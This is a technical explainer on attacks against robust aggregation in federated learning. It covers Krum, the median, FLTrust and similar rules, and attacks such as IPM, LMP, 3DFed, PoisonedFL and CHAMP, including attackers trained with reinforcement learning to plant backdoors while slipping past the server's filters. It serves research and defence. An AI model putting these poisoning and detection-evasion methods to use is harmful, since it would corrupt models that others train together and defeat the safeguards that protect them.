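# Reinforcement learning attacks on robust aggregation in federated learning, and what they cost to run

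## Federated learning, robust aggregation and reinforcement learning in brief

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, or clients, train on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server merges those changes and sends out the updated model. McMahan and colleagues coined the term in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. By 2019, when Avent, Kairouz and colleagues surveyed the field in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Google was using the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard and the voice recogniser for "Hey Siri".

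The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. The usual protection is a robust aggregation rule, which replaces the plain average with a calculation that limits how far a few false updates can move the model. Attackers have designed updates to get around these rules, at first by hand and more recently with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions through trial and a numerical reward.

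### One round of training

Suppose there are $N$ clients. In round $t$ the server samples $n$ of them and sends each the current global model, a vector $w^t$ with $d$ parameters. Client $k$ runs one or more steps of gradient descent on its own data and returns an update $g_k$, also a vector of length $d$. The server combines the updates and moves the model:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\,\mathrm{Aggr}(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

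Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate and Aggr is the aggregation rule. In some papers the clients send their new model minus the old one, and the only change to the formula is that the server adds the aggregate instead of subtracting it.

In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method where nobody expects an attack, Aggr is an average weighted by the size of each client's dataset. It offers no protection at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make any fixed linear combination of the updates equal to any vector $U$ it likes. With equal weights, a client that knows the other updates simply sends $nU$ minus their sum. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

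Much of the theory assumes that honest clients hold IID data, meaning that they all draw examples independently from the same distribution. Real clients' data is mostly not IID. For example, a phone holds its owner's vocabulary, and a children's hospital has different scans from a cancer clinic. Experimenters imitate non-IID data by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. In their 2022 conference paper *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng divide the clients into one group per class. With ten classes, an example of class $c$ goes to group $c$ with probability $q$ and to each other group with probability $(1-q)/9$. Every group therefore gets the same mix of classes at $q = 0.1$, while at their default of $q = 0.5$, half of each group's examples belong to one class.

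### Untargeted and backdoor attacks

Let $F(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ over the clients' data. An untargeted attacker wants $F(w)$ as high as possible, so that the model becomes bad at everything. A backdoor attacker wants the model to work normally except on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In the notation of Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, malicious client $i$ takes some of its examples $(x, y)$, inserts the trigger to get $\hat{x}$, and replaces the label with a target $c^* \neq y$. With $M_1$ such clients and poisoned datasets $D'_i$, the aim is

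$$\min_w \frac{1}{M_1}\sum_{i=1}^{M_1} f(w, D'_i)$$

where $f$ is the loss on one client's dataset. The usual score is the backdoor success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to $c^*$.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give the example of a targeted attack that makes a keyboard suggest one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". They point out that untargeted attacks are easier to notice because they lower overall accuracy, whereas a defender against a targeted attack usually does not know which trigger to look for. In either case, the attacker can corrupt the training data and then follow the protocol, or skip honest training and send whatever vector it wants. The second method, model poisoning, gives the attacker more freedom.

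### Phones and institutions

How often a malicious client can act depends heavily on the type of client. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, which runs across huge numbers of phones or similar devices, from cross-silo training, which runs across a few organisations or data centres.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | up to $10^{10}$ | typically 2–100 |
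| Availability | a fraction at any one time | almost all, almost always |
| Participation | probably once per training task | possibly every round |
| Identity | server cannot address a given client | server knows each client by name |

They give 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training for a typical cross-device task. Sun and colleagues put the population at ten million phones or more, with 100 to 1,000 sampled per round. On those figures, each phone has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being selected in a round, so even over 10,000 rounds it would take part about once on average, at most. By contrast, a compromised hospital in a ten-member consortium could take part in every round.

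According to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), the most prominent production systems are cross-device, and researchers have studied cross-silo training less. Cross-silo partners sometimes split the data by feature, as when a bank and a shop hold different facts about the same customers. They may then exchange intermediate results instead of model updates, in which case the rules described next do not directly apply.

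Attack experiments tend to fall between the two settings. Li, Sun and Zheng simulate 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server samples ten of the 100 each round.

### How the aggregation rules work

Let $f$ now stand for the number of malicious updates among the $n$ that the server wants to withstand.

The simplest robust rules treat each of the $d$ parameters separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server lists the $n$ values that the clients propose for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2k$, with $k$ at least as large as $f$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules are when each of $n$ clients holds $s$ IID examples and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. Up to logarithmic factors,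 the error with the trimmed mean is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

and for strongly convex problems no algorithm can beat that rate. The median adds a term of order $1/s$. More clients shrink the second term and leave the first alone: if the malicious share stays at 10%, recruiting more participants does not wash out the damage.

Krum looks at whole vectors. Blanchard and colleagues first considered picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and found that two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends a vector far away, which drags the centre of all the updates with it, and the other sends that centre. Krum therefore ignores distant updates. Each update $g_i$ gets a score

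$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ holds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $g_i$, and Krum returns the single update with the lowest score. The guarantee needs $2f + 2 < n$, IID honest updates, and a true gradient that is large compared with the noise in those updates. Near the end of training the gradient becomes small, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients can then use the noise to bias the choice.

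Returning one update wastes the work of everyone else. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the best scores, and practitioners generally prefer it, although it had no robustness proof until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. (Blanchard and colleagues had analysed a slower version that removes each winner and scores the remainder again.) Their measure of robustness is a worst-case ratio:

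$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|\mathrm{Aggr}(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar{g}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|g_i - \bar{g}_S\|^2}$$

Here $S$ is the set of $n - f$ honest clients and $\bar{g}_S$ is their mean update. The supremum runs over all possible updates and all choices of $S$. Every rule has $\kappa^* \geq f/(n-2f)$. With ten updates, two of them malicious, this lower bound is one third. For the same case, Bareilles and colleagues bound $\kappa^*$ between 1 and about 7.8 for Krum, and between about 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with $m = 8$.

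The denominator of that ratio is the variance of the honest updates, so a finite $\kappa^*$ only bounds a rule's error in proportion to how much those updates differ. Non-IID data make them differ more, which lets a malicious update deviate further and still pass for an unusual honest one.

The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of unsquared distances $\sum_k \alpha_k \|z - g_k\|$, where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of client $k$. It tolerates corruption of up to half the total weight. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) applies it to the clients' model parameters rather than their gradients, and computes it by a short series of weighted averages that takes about three times the usual communication. Because the server needs only these averages, the method works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that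 shows the server only the sum of the updates, whereas Krum requires the server to see every update. The method assumes that clients follow the averaging protocol honestly, even if the parameters they submit are false.

Norm clipping limits length alone. The server replaces each update by

$$\frac{g_k}{\max(1, \|g_k\|/M)}$$

so that no update is longer than $M$, and then averages. Its natural target is the boosted backdoor, in which an attacker multiplies its update to cancel out the averaging. With 30 equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, the multiplier is 30. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with one attacker present in every round. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor at almost no cost in ordinary accuracy, while a bound of 5 did not suffice without added noise. In most rounds nine out of ten honest updates had a norm below 2,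 so the useful range was narrow.

FLTrust gives the server a reference point of its own. In Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server collects a small clean dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples, and computes its own update $g_0$ from it each round. Every client update gets a trust score equal to its cosine similarity with $g_0$, or zero if that similarity is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and takes the average weighted by trust:

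$$\mathrm{Aggr} = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i, \qquad TS_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

FLTrust can work with more than half the clients malicious because it bases trust on clean data rather than on a majority of clients. Cao and colleagues report a test error of 0.04 on the MNIST digits with 60% malicious clients, the same as FedAvg without an attack. They tested attacks adapted to FLTrust, but only ones that an optimiser computes afresh in each round. FLTrust also needs the clean data to resemble the clients' data reasonably well.

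Four further defences appear in the backdoor experiments. *FLAME* (2021) clusters the updates by cosine distance and drops the outliers, clips the rest to the median norm, and adds Gaussian noise. RLR, from *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020), adjusts the server's learning rate for each parameter according to how much the clients agree on the sign of its change. *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a learned backdoor attack, classes FLARE with FLAME among the methods that cluster updates and filter out anomalous ones. It describes FLDetector as analysing patterns in the gradients to find clients that deviate.

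Sampling complicates all of these tolerances, because $f$ counts the malicious clients in a single round, not in the population. In Li, Sun and Zheng's set-up, each round samples ten clients from a population that is 20% malicious, so it includes two malicious clients on average. Under the hypergeometric distribution, about 11% of rounds (roughly 110 of their 1,000) include four or more, which exceeds Krum's limit for $n = 10$. About 2.5% (roughly 25 rounds) include five or more, at which point the median loses its guarantee. The per-round theory does not cover an attacker who can wait for such rounds and exploit them.

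### Five updates, one of them malicious

In a simple example, the model has a single parameter, and four honest clients send the values 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, whose mean is 1.0. An attacker controls a fifth client and wants the aggregate to be as low as possible. The attacker sends either a crude value of −6 or a moderate value of 0.6.

| Rule | Malicious client sends −6 | Malicious client sends 0.6 |
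|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.40 | 0.92 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean, $k = 1$ | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Clipping at $M = 2$, then mean | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Krum, $f = 1$ | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 4$ | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The crude value reverses the sign of the mean, so the model moves the wrong way. The median stays at 0.9 whatever low number the attacker picks.

For Krum, $n - f - 2 = 2$, so each score is the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest other updates. When the malicious update is −6, the honest scores are 0.89, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.45, in the order above, and the malicious score is $6.4^2 + 6.9^2 \approx 88.6$. Krum returns 1.2, and the attack fails completely. When the malicious update is 0.6, the honest scores are 0.29, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.45, and the malicious score is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$. This is the lowest score, so Krum returns the malicious update. Multi-Krum discards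 the honest update of 1.5 because it has the highest score, and the average of the remaining updates is lower than the plain mean of all five.

A small change to an aggregation rule can change its result. The original Krum discards the $f + 1$ furthest updates when it scores each update. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that discards only $f$, and Bareilles and colleagues use the same count. This version includes one more neighbour in each score, and it returns 0.9 in both columns.

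### Two myopic attacks

Inner product manipulation (IPM), from *Fall of Empires* (2019), has every malicious client send $-\varepsilon$ times the mean of the honest updates. The aim is a negative inner product between the aggregate and the true gradient, so that the model climbs the loss where it should descend. Under a plain average with $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, the aggregate is

$$\frac{(n - f) - \varepsilon f}{n}\,\bar{g}_S$$

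which changes sign once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $(n-f)/f$. The −6 in the table is IPM with $\varepsilon = 6$, where anything above 4 would have done. The median can fail too when honest updates straddle zero. The paper's illustration has honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and malicious values of −4 and −2; the median is −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.1.

Against Krum, IPM uses a small $\varepsilon$ and relies on numbers. When $n = 2f + 3$, each score counts $f + 1$ neighbours, and a malicious update has $f - 1$ exact copies of itself at distance zero. Only two honest distances enter its score. If the honest updates scatter widely compared with the length of their mean, the malicious vector wins. (Identical updates can also be a giveaway: the paper on RLR describes an earlier defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh that lowers the learning rate of clients whose updates point the same way,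 to zero for exact duplicates.)

Local model poisoning (LMP), by Fang and colleagues, tailors the attack to the rule. Cao and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem. Let $g$ be the aggregate if everyone behaved honestly, $g'$ the aggregate with poisoned updates from the malicious clients, and $s$ the vector of signs of $g$. The attacker solves

$$\max\; s^{\top}(g - g')$$

over the updates it controls. It looks for the submissions that push the aggregate furthest against its honest direction after the server has applied its rule. In the five-client example with Krum, that means finding the lowest value that Krum would still choose, which is about 0.485. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues report that LMP against Krum raised the test error from 0.10 to 0.90.

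Both attacks require a lot of information. IPM needs the mean of the honest updates in the current round, and *Fall of Empires* assumes attackers who know everything. Li, Sun and Zheng observe that attackers usually cannot obtain this mean in practice. The strong form of LMP needs the aggregation rule and every honest client's update. A partial-knowledge form needs only the malicious clients' own data and updates, but it is much weaker against the coordinate-wise median.

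IPM and LMP are also both myopic, in that each maximises the damage in the current round and ignores the next. Li, Sun and Zheng compared their learned attack with the full-knowledge versions of both, and found that accuracy rebounded under those but stayed low under the learned policy.

### Reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process describes how each action changes the situation that follows, which is needed for planning over many rounds. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for each step. For an attacker in federated learning, the state might include the global model, the action might be the malicious update, and the transition would cover everything the honest clients and the server do before the next round. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the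 present state and action. A server that evaluates clients by their past behaviour breaks that condition unless the state includes the relevant history.

A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The aim is a policy with a high expected return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over time:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one attack earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the server then filters it out, while a second attack earns 1, 2 and 3 in successive rounds. Their returns are 3 and 1 with $\gamma = 0$, and 3 and about 5.2 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A myopic attack corresponds to $\gamma = 0$. Li, Sun and Zheng do not discount rewards ($\gamma = 1$), which causes no problem when the number of attack steps is fixed. *Meta Stackelberg Game* includes a discount factor.

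To improve a policy by gradient ascent, one needs the derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. Take a single decision, where the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$ and earns $R(a)$. The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

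The last expression is an average over the policy's own actions, so one can estimate it by acting $K$ times and averaging the reward times the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(a_k)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k)$$

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992. It makes actions that led to higher rewards more probable. Over several steps, $\log \pi_\theta(a)$ becomes the sum $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ and $R$ becomes the return of the whole sequence. The transition probabilities do not appear in the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$.

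REINFORCE is useful against an aggregation rule because it needs only the final reward, not the reward's gradient. Krum's output jumps from one client's update to another's as the malicious value changes, so it has no useful gradient at the jump. However, REINFORCE gives a noisy estimate when it has few samples, and in federated learning a sample may take a full round. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward so far, from the reward. The expected gradient stays the same, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)] = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise.

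Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of experience for several steps while limiting how much any step can change the probabilities of the actions taken. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is an actor-critic method. Its actor network outputs a single action for each state, and two critic networks learn to predict the return from that action. TD3 uses the lower of the two predictions as its estimate. The actor has no log-probabilities to differentiate, so it improves by following the slope of a critic's prediction. REINFORCE, PPO and TD3 are all policy-gradient methods. Li, Sun and Zheng train their attackers with TD3 and PPO, and Yu and colleagues build theirs on REINFORCE.

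## What the attacker can observe, and how it becomes a reward

To use REINFORCE, PPO or TD3, an attacker has to describe its situation as states, actions and transitions, and it needs a reward it can measure. Measuring the reward is the hard part, because a client sees only its own data and the models the server sends it.

### The attack as a decision problem

Li, Sun and Zheng assume that all malicious clients cooperate under one leader. The leader knows the server's aggregation rule, learning rate and sampling rate, as well as the number of clients and rounds, but has no access to the honest clients' data. A round counts as a step of the attack only if the server samples at least one malicious client. Step $\tau$ takes place in round $t_\tau$, and the attack has $H$ steps.

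- The state is the pair $(w^{t_\tau}, A_\tau)$, the current global model and the set of malicious clients that the server has just sampled.
- The action is the update that each of those clients sends. Malicious clients outside the sample send nothing.
- The transition runs to the next step, so it includes any rounds in between in which the server samples only honest clients.
- The reward is the change in the global model's loss from one step to the next.

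The malicious clients share one policy, so it does not matter which of them the server picked, and Li, Sun and Zheng replace the set $A_\tau$ with the number of malicious clients picked. This works only if the server treats all clients alike. Li, Sun and Zheng suggest adding the history to the state, or using a recurrent network, as a possible extension for servers that keep a record on each client.

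The state and the action each contain at least as many numbers as the model has parameters, so for large networks the attacker must also compress both. The next section covers this compression.

### A reward that adds up to the final loss

With $F(w)$ again the average loss over the clients' data, the reward is

$$r_\tau = F(w^{t_{\tau+1}}) - F(w^{t_\tau})$$

When the attacker adds up the rewards, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

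$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1} r_\tau = F(w^{t_H}) - F(w^{t_0})$$

The attacker has no influence on $F(w^{t_0})$, the loss before its first action. Maximising the expected sum of rewards is therefore the same as maximising the expected final loss, and the attacker does not care how the loss got there. Take two attacks on a model whose loss starts at 0.5:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of rewards |
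|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under attack A | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss under attack B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Attack A earns 0.6 at once, after which the server filters out its updates and honest training repairs some of the damage. Attack B earns only 0.1 in the first step. A myopic attacker would choose A and finish far behind. (A's later rewards are negative. Li, Sun and Zheng formally define the reward as non-negative, but that cannot hold in general, since honest training lowers the loss whenever the attack fails.)

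The cancellation depends on the absence of discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, the sum becomes

$$\gamma^{H-1}F(w^{t_H}) - F(w^{t_0}) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{\tau=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{\tau-1}F(w^{t_\tau})$$

so the losses along the way count as well, and the early ones count most. In the example, an attacker with $\gamma$ below about 0.56 would still prefer A.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured what a myopic attack can lose in this way. They ran LMP, the attack tailored to the aggregation rule, against a trimmed mean on MNIST and tracked the share of the malicious update's coordinates that changed sign from one round to the next. The share was about 10% in roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. It exceeded 40% over about the last 1,500 rounds, when the attack often pushed a parameter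 up in one round and down in the next, and the model recovered.

Li, Sun and Zheng saw accuracy rebound under IPM and LMP, but not under their learned policy. In one run against a median with norm clipping, the rebound followed a sharp drop around round 200, when the server happened to sample five malicious clients at once. Li, Sun and Zheng attribute the absence of a rebound under their policy to its foresight. This is plausible, but the learned attack also constructs its updates differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning ahead.

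For backdoors, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, use a different reward. Let $F_b(w)$ be the average loss on the malicious clients' poisoned datasets, which is low when the backdoor works. If the server samples a malicious client in round $t$, the reward is

$$r^t = -\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda F(w^{t+1}) + (1-\lambda)F_b(w^{t+1})\right]$$

and otherwise it is zero. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances normal behaviour against the backdoor. This reward measures how good the model currently is for the attacker, where the untargeted reward measures a change, so nothing cancels. A policy earns more if it plants the backdoor early and keeps it alive.

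### Three sources of feedback

Both rewards contain $F$, an average over data that the attacker does not have, so the attacker uses a substitute. Published attacks get this substitute from three sources.

The most direct is the new global model, which every sampled client receives. The attacker can run it on its own examples to estimate the loss or the backdoor success rate, although with non-IID data its examples may be a poor sample of everyone else's. It can also compare two models that it received at different times. Li, Sun and Zheng compute

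$$\bar{g}_\tau = \frac{w^{t_{\tau-1}} - w^{t_\tau}}{\eta\,(t_\tau - t_{\tau-1})}$$

which is the server's average aggregate over the rounds between two attack steps.

An acceptance signal is an estimate of whether the server included the malicious update in the aggregate. Servers do not report this, so the attacker has to infer it from the global model.

The attacker can also compute a local score on its own candidate model before sending anything to the server. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AMA*, perturb the parameters of the malicious client's model to mislead its predictions as much as possible, using only that client's data. They need neither the honest updates nor the aggregation rule, and they report a larger impact than earlier attacks against FedAvg, the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and two other rules. The attack, which they call adaptive, adapts to the local model and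 data but does not adjust if the server starts rejecting its updates. A local score measures how harmful an update would be if the server used it, but not whether the server will use it.

An attacker who knows the defence can partly fill that gap by imitating the server instead of observing which updates it accepts. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack called Fed-ADR, in which malicious clients first send their updates to a coordinating machine. The machine has the server's aggregation rule and defences. It uses the malicious clients' unaltered updates as stand-ins for the honest ones, and adjusts the poisoned updates until they should pass. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92.62% to 9.22% even though the server ran MUD-HoG, a defence that tracks each client's history.

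The same measurement can come from different sources. For example, the reward in the POLAR attack of Yu and colleagues is the improvement in backdoor success rate. This rate is a local score if the attacker computes it on its candidate, and feedback from the server if the attacker computes it on the new global model.

### Other clients, delays and missing rounds

The global model reflects everyone's updates, and how well an attacker can pick out its own contribution depends on the aggregation rule. In the earlier example, with honest updates of 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, Krum returned the malicious update of 0.6. Krum passes on a single update unchanged, so an attacker who knows the server's learning rate and receives the models before and after the round can see that the step matches its own submission exactly.

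Under the median, the same attacker sees a step of 0.9, which is an honest client's value. The median of the other four clients would have been 1.05, so the attacker did lower the result, but it cannot tell this by comparing its submission with the step. Because the median takes each parameter from a different client, it barely makes sense to ask whether the rule accepted a particular submission.

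Where the effect is small compared with the ordinary variation between rounds, an attacker has to average. Suppose that one kind of update raises the loss by $\delta$ more than another, and that the change in loss varies from round to round with standard deviation $\sigma$ for unrelated reasons. After $K$ rounds of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. For $\delta$ to be twice that, the attacker needs

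$$K = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the noise is five times the effect, this comes to 200 rounds for each kind of update. The calculation also assumes that the model and the honest clients behave the same way throughout, but their behavior changes as the model trains.

Feedback also arrives late. A client that sends an update in round $t$ sees the resulting model only if the server samples it, or an accomplice, in round $t+1$. Otherwise, the attacker next sees the model after at least one round of training by honest clients only. In the standard set-up of Li, Sun and Zheng, about one round in ten has no malicious client, and the share of such rounds can be far larger in real deployments.

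These gaps distort the reward. If an update raises the loss by 0.3 and the server samples a malicious client again in the next round, the untargeted reward is 0.3. If three honest rounds come in between and each lowers the loss by 0.1, the reward for the same update is 0. The reward of Li, Wu and colleagues avoids this by using $w^{t+1}$, the model straight after the attack. That model is always available in a simulator, but a live attacker may never see it.

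### Attacks that infer acceptance

In the backdoor attack *3DFed* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2023), the attacker implants indicators in the malicious model and looks for them in the next global model to learn what happened to its last update. It then adjusts three kinds of disguise. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes these as a training constraint that keeps the backdoored model close to the previous global model, noise that makes the malicious updates differ from one another, and decoy updates conspicuous enough to make the backdoored ones look ordinary.

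Wan and colleagues tested 3DFed with 20 clients per round, four of them always malicious. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was 97.3% under Multi-Krum, which rejected none of the malicious updates and a quarter of the honest ones. The rate was 97.5% under FLAME, but on CIFAR-100 FLAME caught every malicious update and held the rate to 1%. Wan and colleagues' own defence, MARS, which looks for neurons that react unusually strongly to changes in their input, kept it below 10% on CIFAR-10. These results do not show how much the indicator contributes, because 3DFed uses its disguises at the same time. Because attackers are present in every round, they also get a fresh indicator reading each time. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, criticises 3DFed's assumption of continuous selection as unrealistic.

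PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, handles noisier feedback by combining a large amount of it. The attacker injects fake clients, knows nothing about the defence, and sees no honest updates. At the start, it draws a random sign for each of the model's $d$ parameters. Every malicious update follows those signs, so updates from different rounds cannot cancel each other out.

To find out whether its updates are getting through, the attacker looks at how the global model has changed over the last 50 rounds and counts the parameters that moved in the chosen direction. If the server had filtered everything out, each parameter would match with probability one half, and the count would follow a binomial distribution:

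$$X \sim \mathrm{Bin}(d, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The attacker concludes that the attack is working if this many matches would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, it makes its updates smaller. For a model with 100,000 parameters, about 50,370 matches (50.4%) are enough, so the test can detect a very faint influence among the honest updates. But with a 50-round window, the attacker reacts slowly when the server changes its behaviour.

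Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and sampled 10% of all clients per round. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including plain averaging, the attack raised the test error by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 cases, the model ended at or near random guessing. The attack's policy is a fixed direction and a rule for when to shrink, with no reinforcement learning involved.

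*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes a more refined acceptance signal. Its backdoor attack, CHAMP, adapts membership inference, a technique for deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. The attacker uses it to check whether its own poisoned examples have, in effect, entered the training of the global model.

In each round, the malicious client splits its data into six parts. It puts the trigger on 30%, 20% and 10% of the images from one class in three of the parts, leaves the other three clean, and trains a small reference model on each part. It then trains a classifier to tell the poisoned reference models from the clean ones by their outputs on triggered images. It runs the new global model on triggered images and passes those outputs to the classifier. The signal $v_t$ is the fraction of those outputs that the classifier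 labels as coming from a poisoned model.

The signal sets the balance between attack and disguise. The client trains its next update on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}^t = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pois}}$ rewards the backdoor and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}$ penalises distance from the previous global model. The weight $\alpha_t$ is one minus the average of $v$ over the last three or five rounds, depending on the dataset. When the backdoor seems absent from the global model, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the client concentrates on blending in. As the signal rises, the client poisons harder. The formula for $\alpha_t$ is fixed in advance, so CHAMP responds to feedback without learning a policy.

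McGaughey and colleagues compared CHAMP with an ordinary backdoor attack under nine robust rules. Among these, Bulyan applies Multi-Krum and then a trimmed mean, and AlignIns selects updates by their direction. FoolsGold is the defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh mentioned earlier. The table gives the final backdoor success rates in per cent.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
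|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 3.1 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 99.2 | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Bulyan | 0.0 | 96.1 | 0.8 | 82.1 |
| AlignIns | 0.2 | 98.4 | 2.5 | 33.6 |
| RLR | 29.9 | 99.8 | 26.2 | 97.4 |
| Median | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 37.4 |
| Geometric median | 99.8 | 98.0 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| FoolsGold | 98.8 | 98.6 | 47.0 | 47.5 |

Most of the large gains are against rules that keep or discard whole updates, where the attacker can predict a yes-or-no outcome: whether its update will be kept. McGaughey and colleagues note that their classifier cannot make strong predictions under the median and the trimmed mean, because those rules work parameter by parameter. Under the geometric median and FoolsGold, the ordinary attack was already about as effective as with no defence, so there was little left to gain.

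The conditions favoured the attacker. Only one of the ten clients was malicious, but all ten had IID data and took part in every round, so the attacker got a signal each round with noise from only nine other clients. The figures also use the best of three distance measures for each case. Against Krum on CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% with Euclidean distance but 2.5% with cosine similarity, and an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule would not know which to choose. McGaughey and colleagues recommend the third measure, the Huber loss, in that situation. The attack was also sometimes visible in ordinary accuracy, which under Krum on Fashion-MNIST was 81.7%, compared with 88.2% under the ordinary attack.

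They also tried a simpler signal, the backdoor success rate of the global model. Updates guided by this signal got past the filters after relatively few rounds. But the success rate did not rise immediately after the server accepted an update, so the client kept disguising itself when it could have poisoned the model more aggressively. The classifier detected the change sooner. The same lag would cause an attacker that learns from rewards to credit the wrong action.

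### A hidden reputation score

Some servers score each client on its behaviour over many rounds and keep the score secret. The attacker then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent never sees the state directly and has to infer it from what it observes. Defenders can use the same framework. In *TrustFed* (2023), the server has to infer a hidden state that lists which clients are malicious.

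A small example shows how the inference works. Suppose the server either trusts a malicious client or ignores it, and the attacker starts out 80% confident that it is trusted. After each round, it checks whether the global model moved the way it wanted. Say that this happens 70% of the time if the server trusts the client, and 40% of the time if it does not, thanks to the other clients' updates. After one disappointing round, Bayes' rule gives

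$$P(\text{trusted}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

A second bad round lowers this to 0.5 and a third to 0.33, so it takes three bad rounds before the attacker thinks the server is probably ignoring it. It would take more rounds if the two probabilities were closer together, and the attacker would never find out if they were equal.

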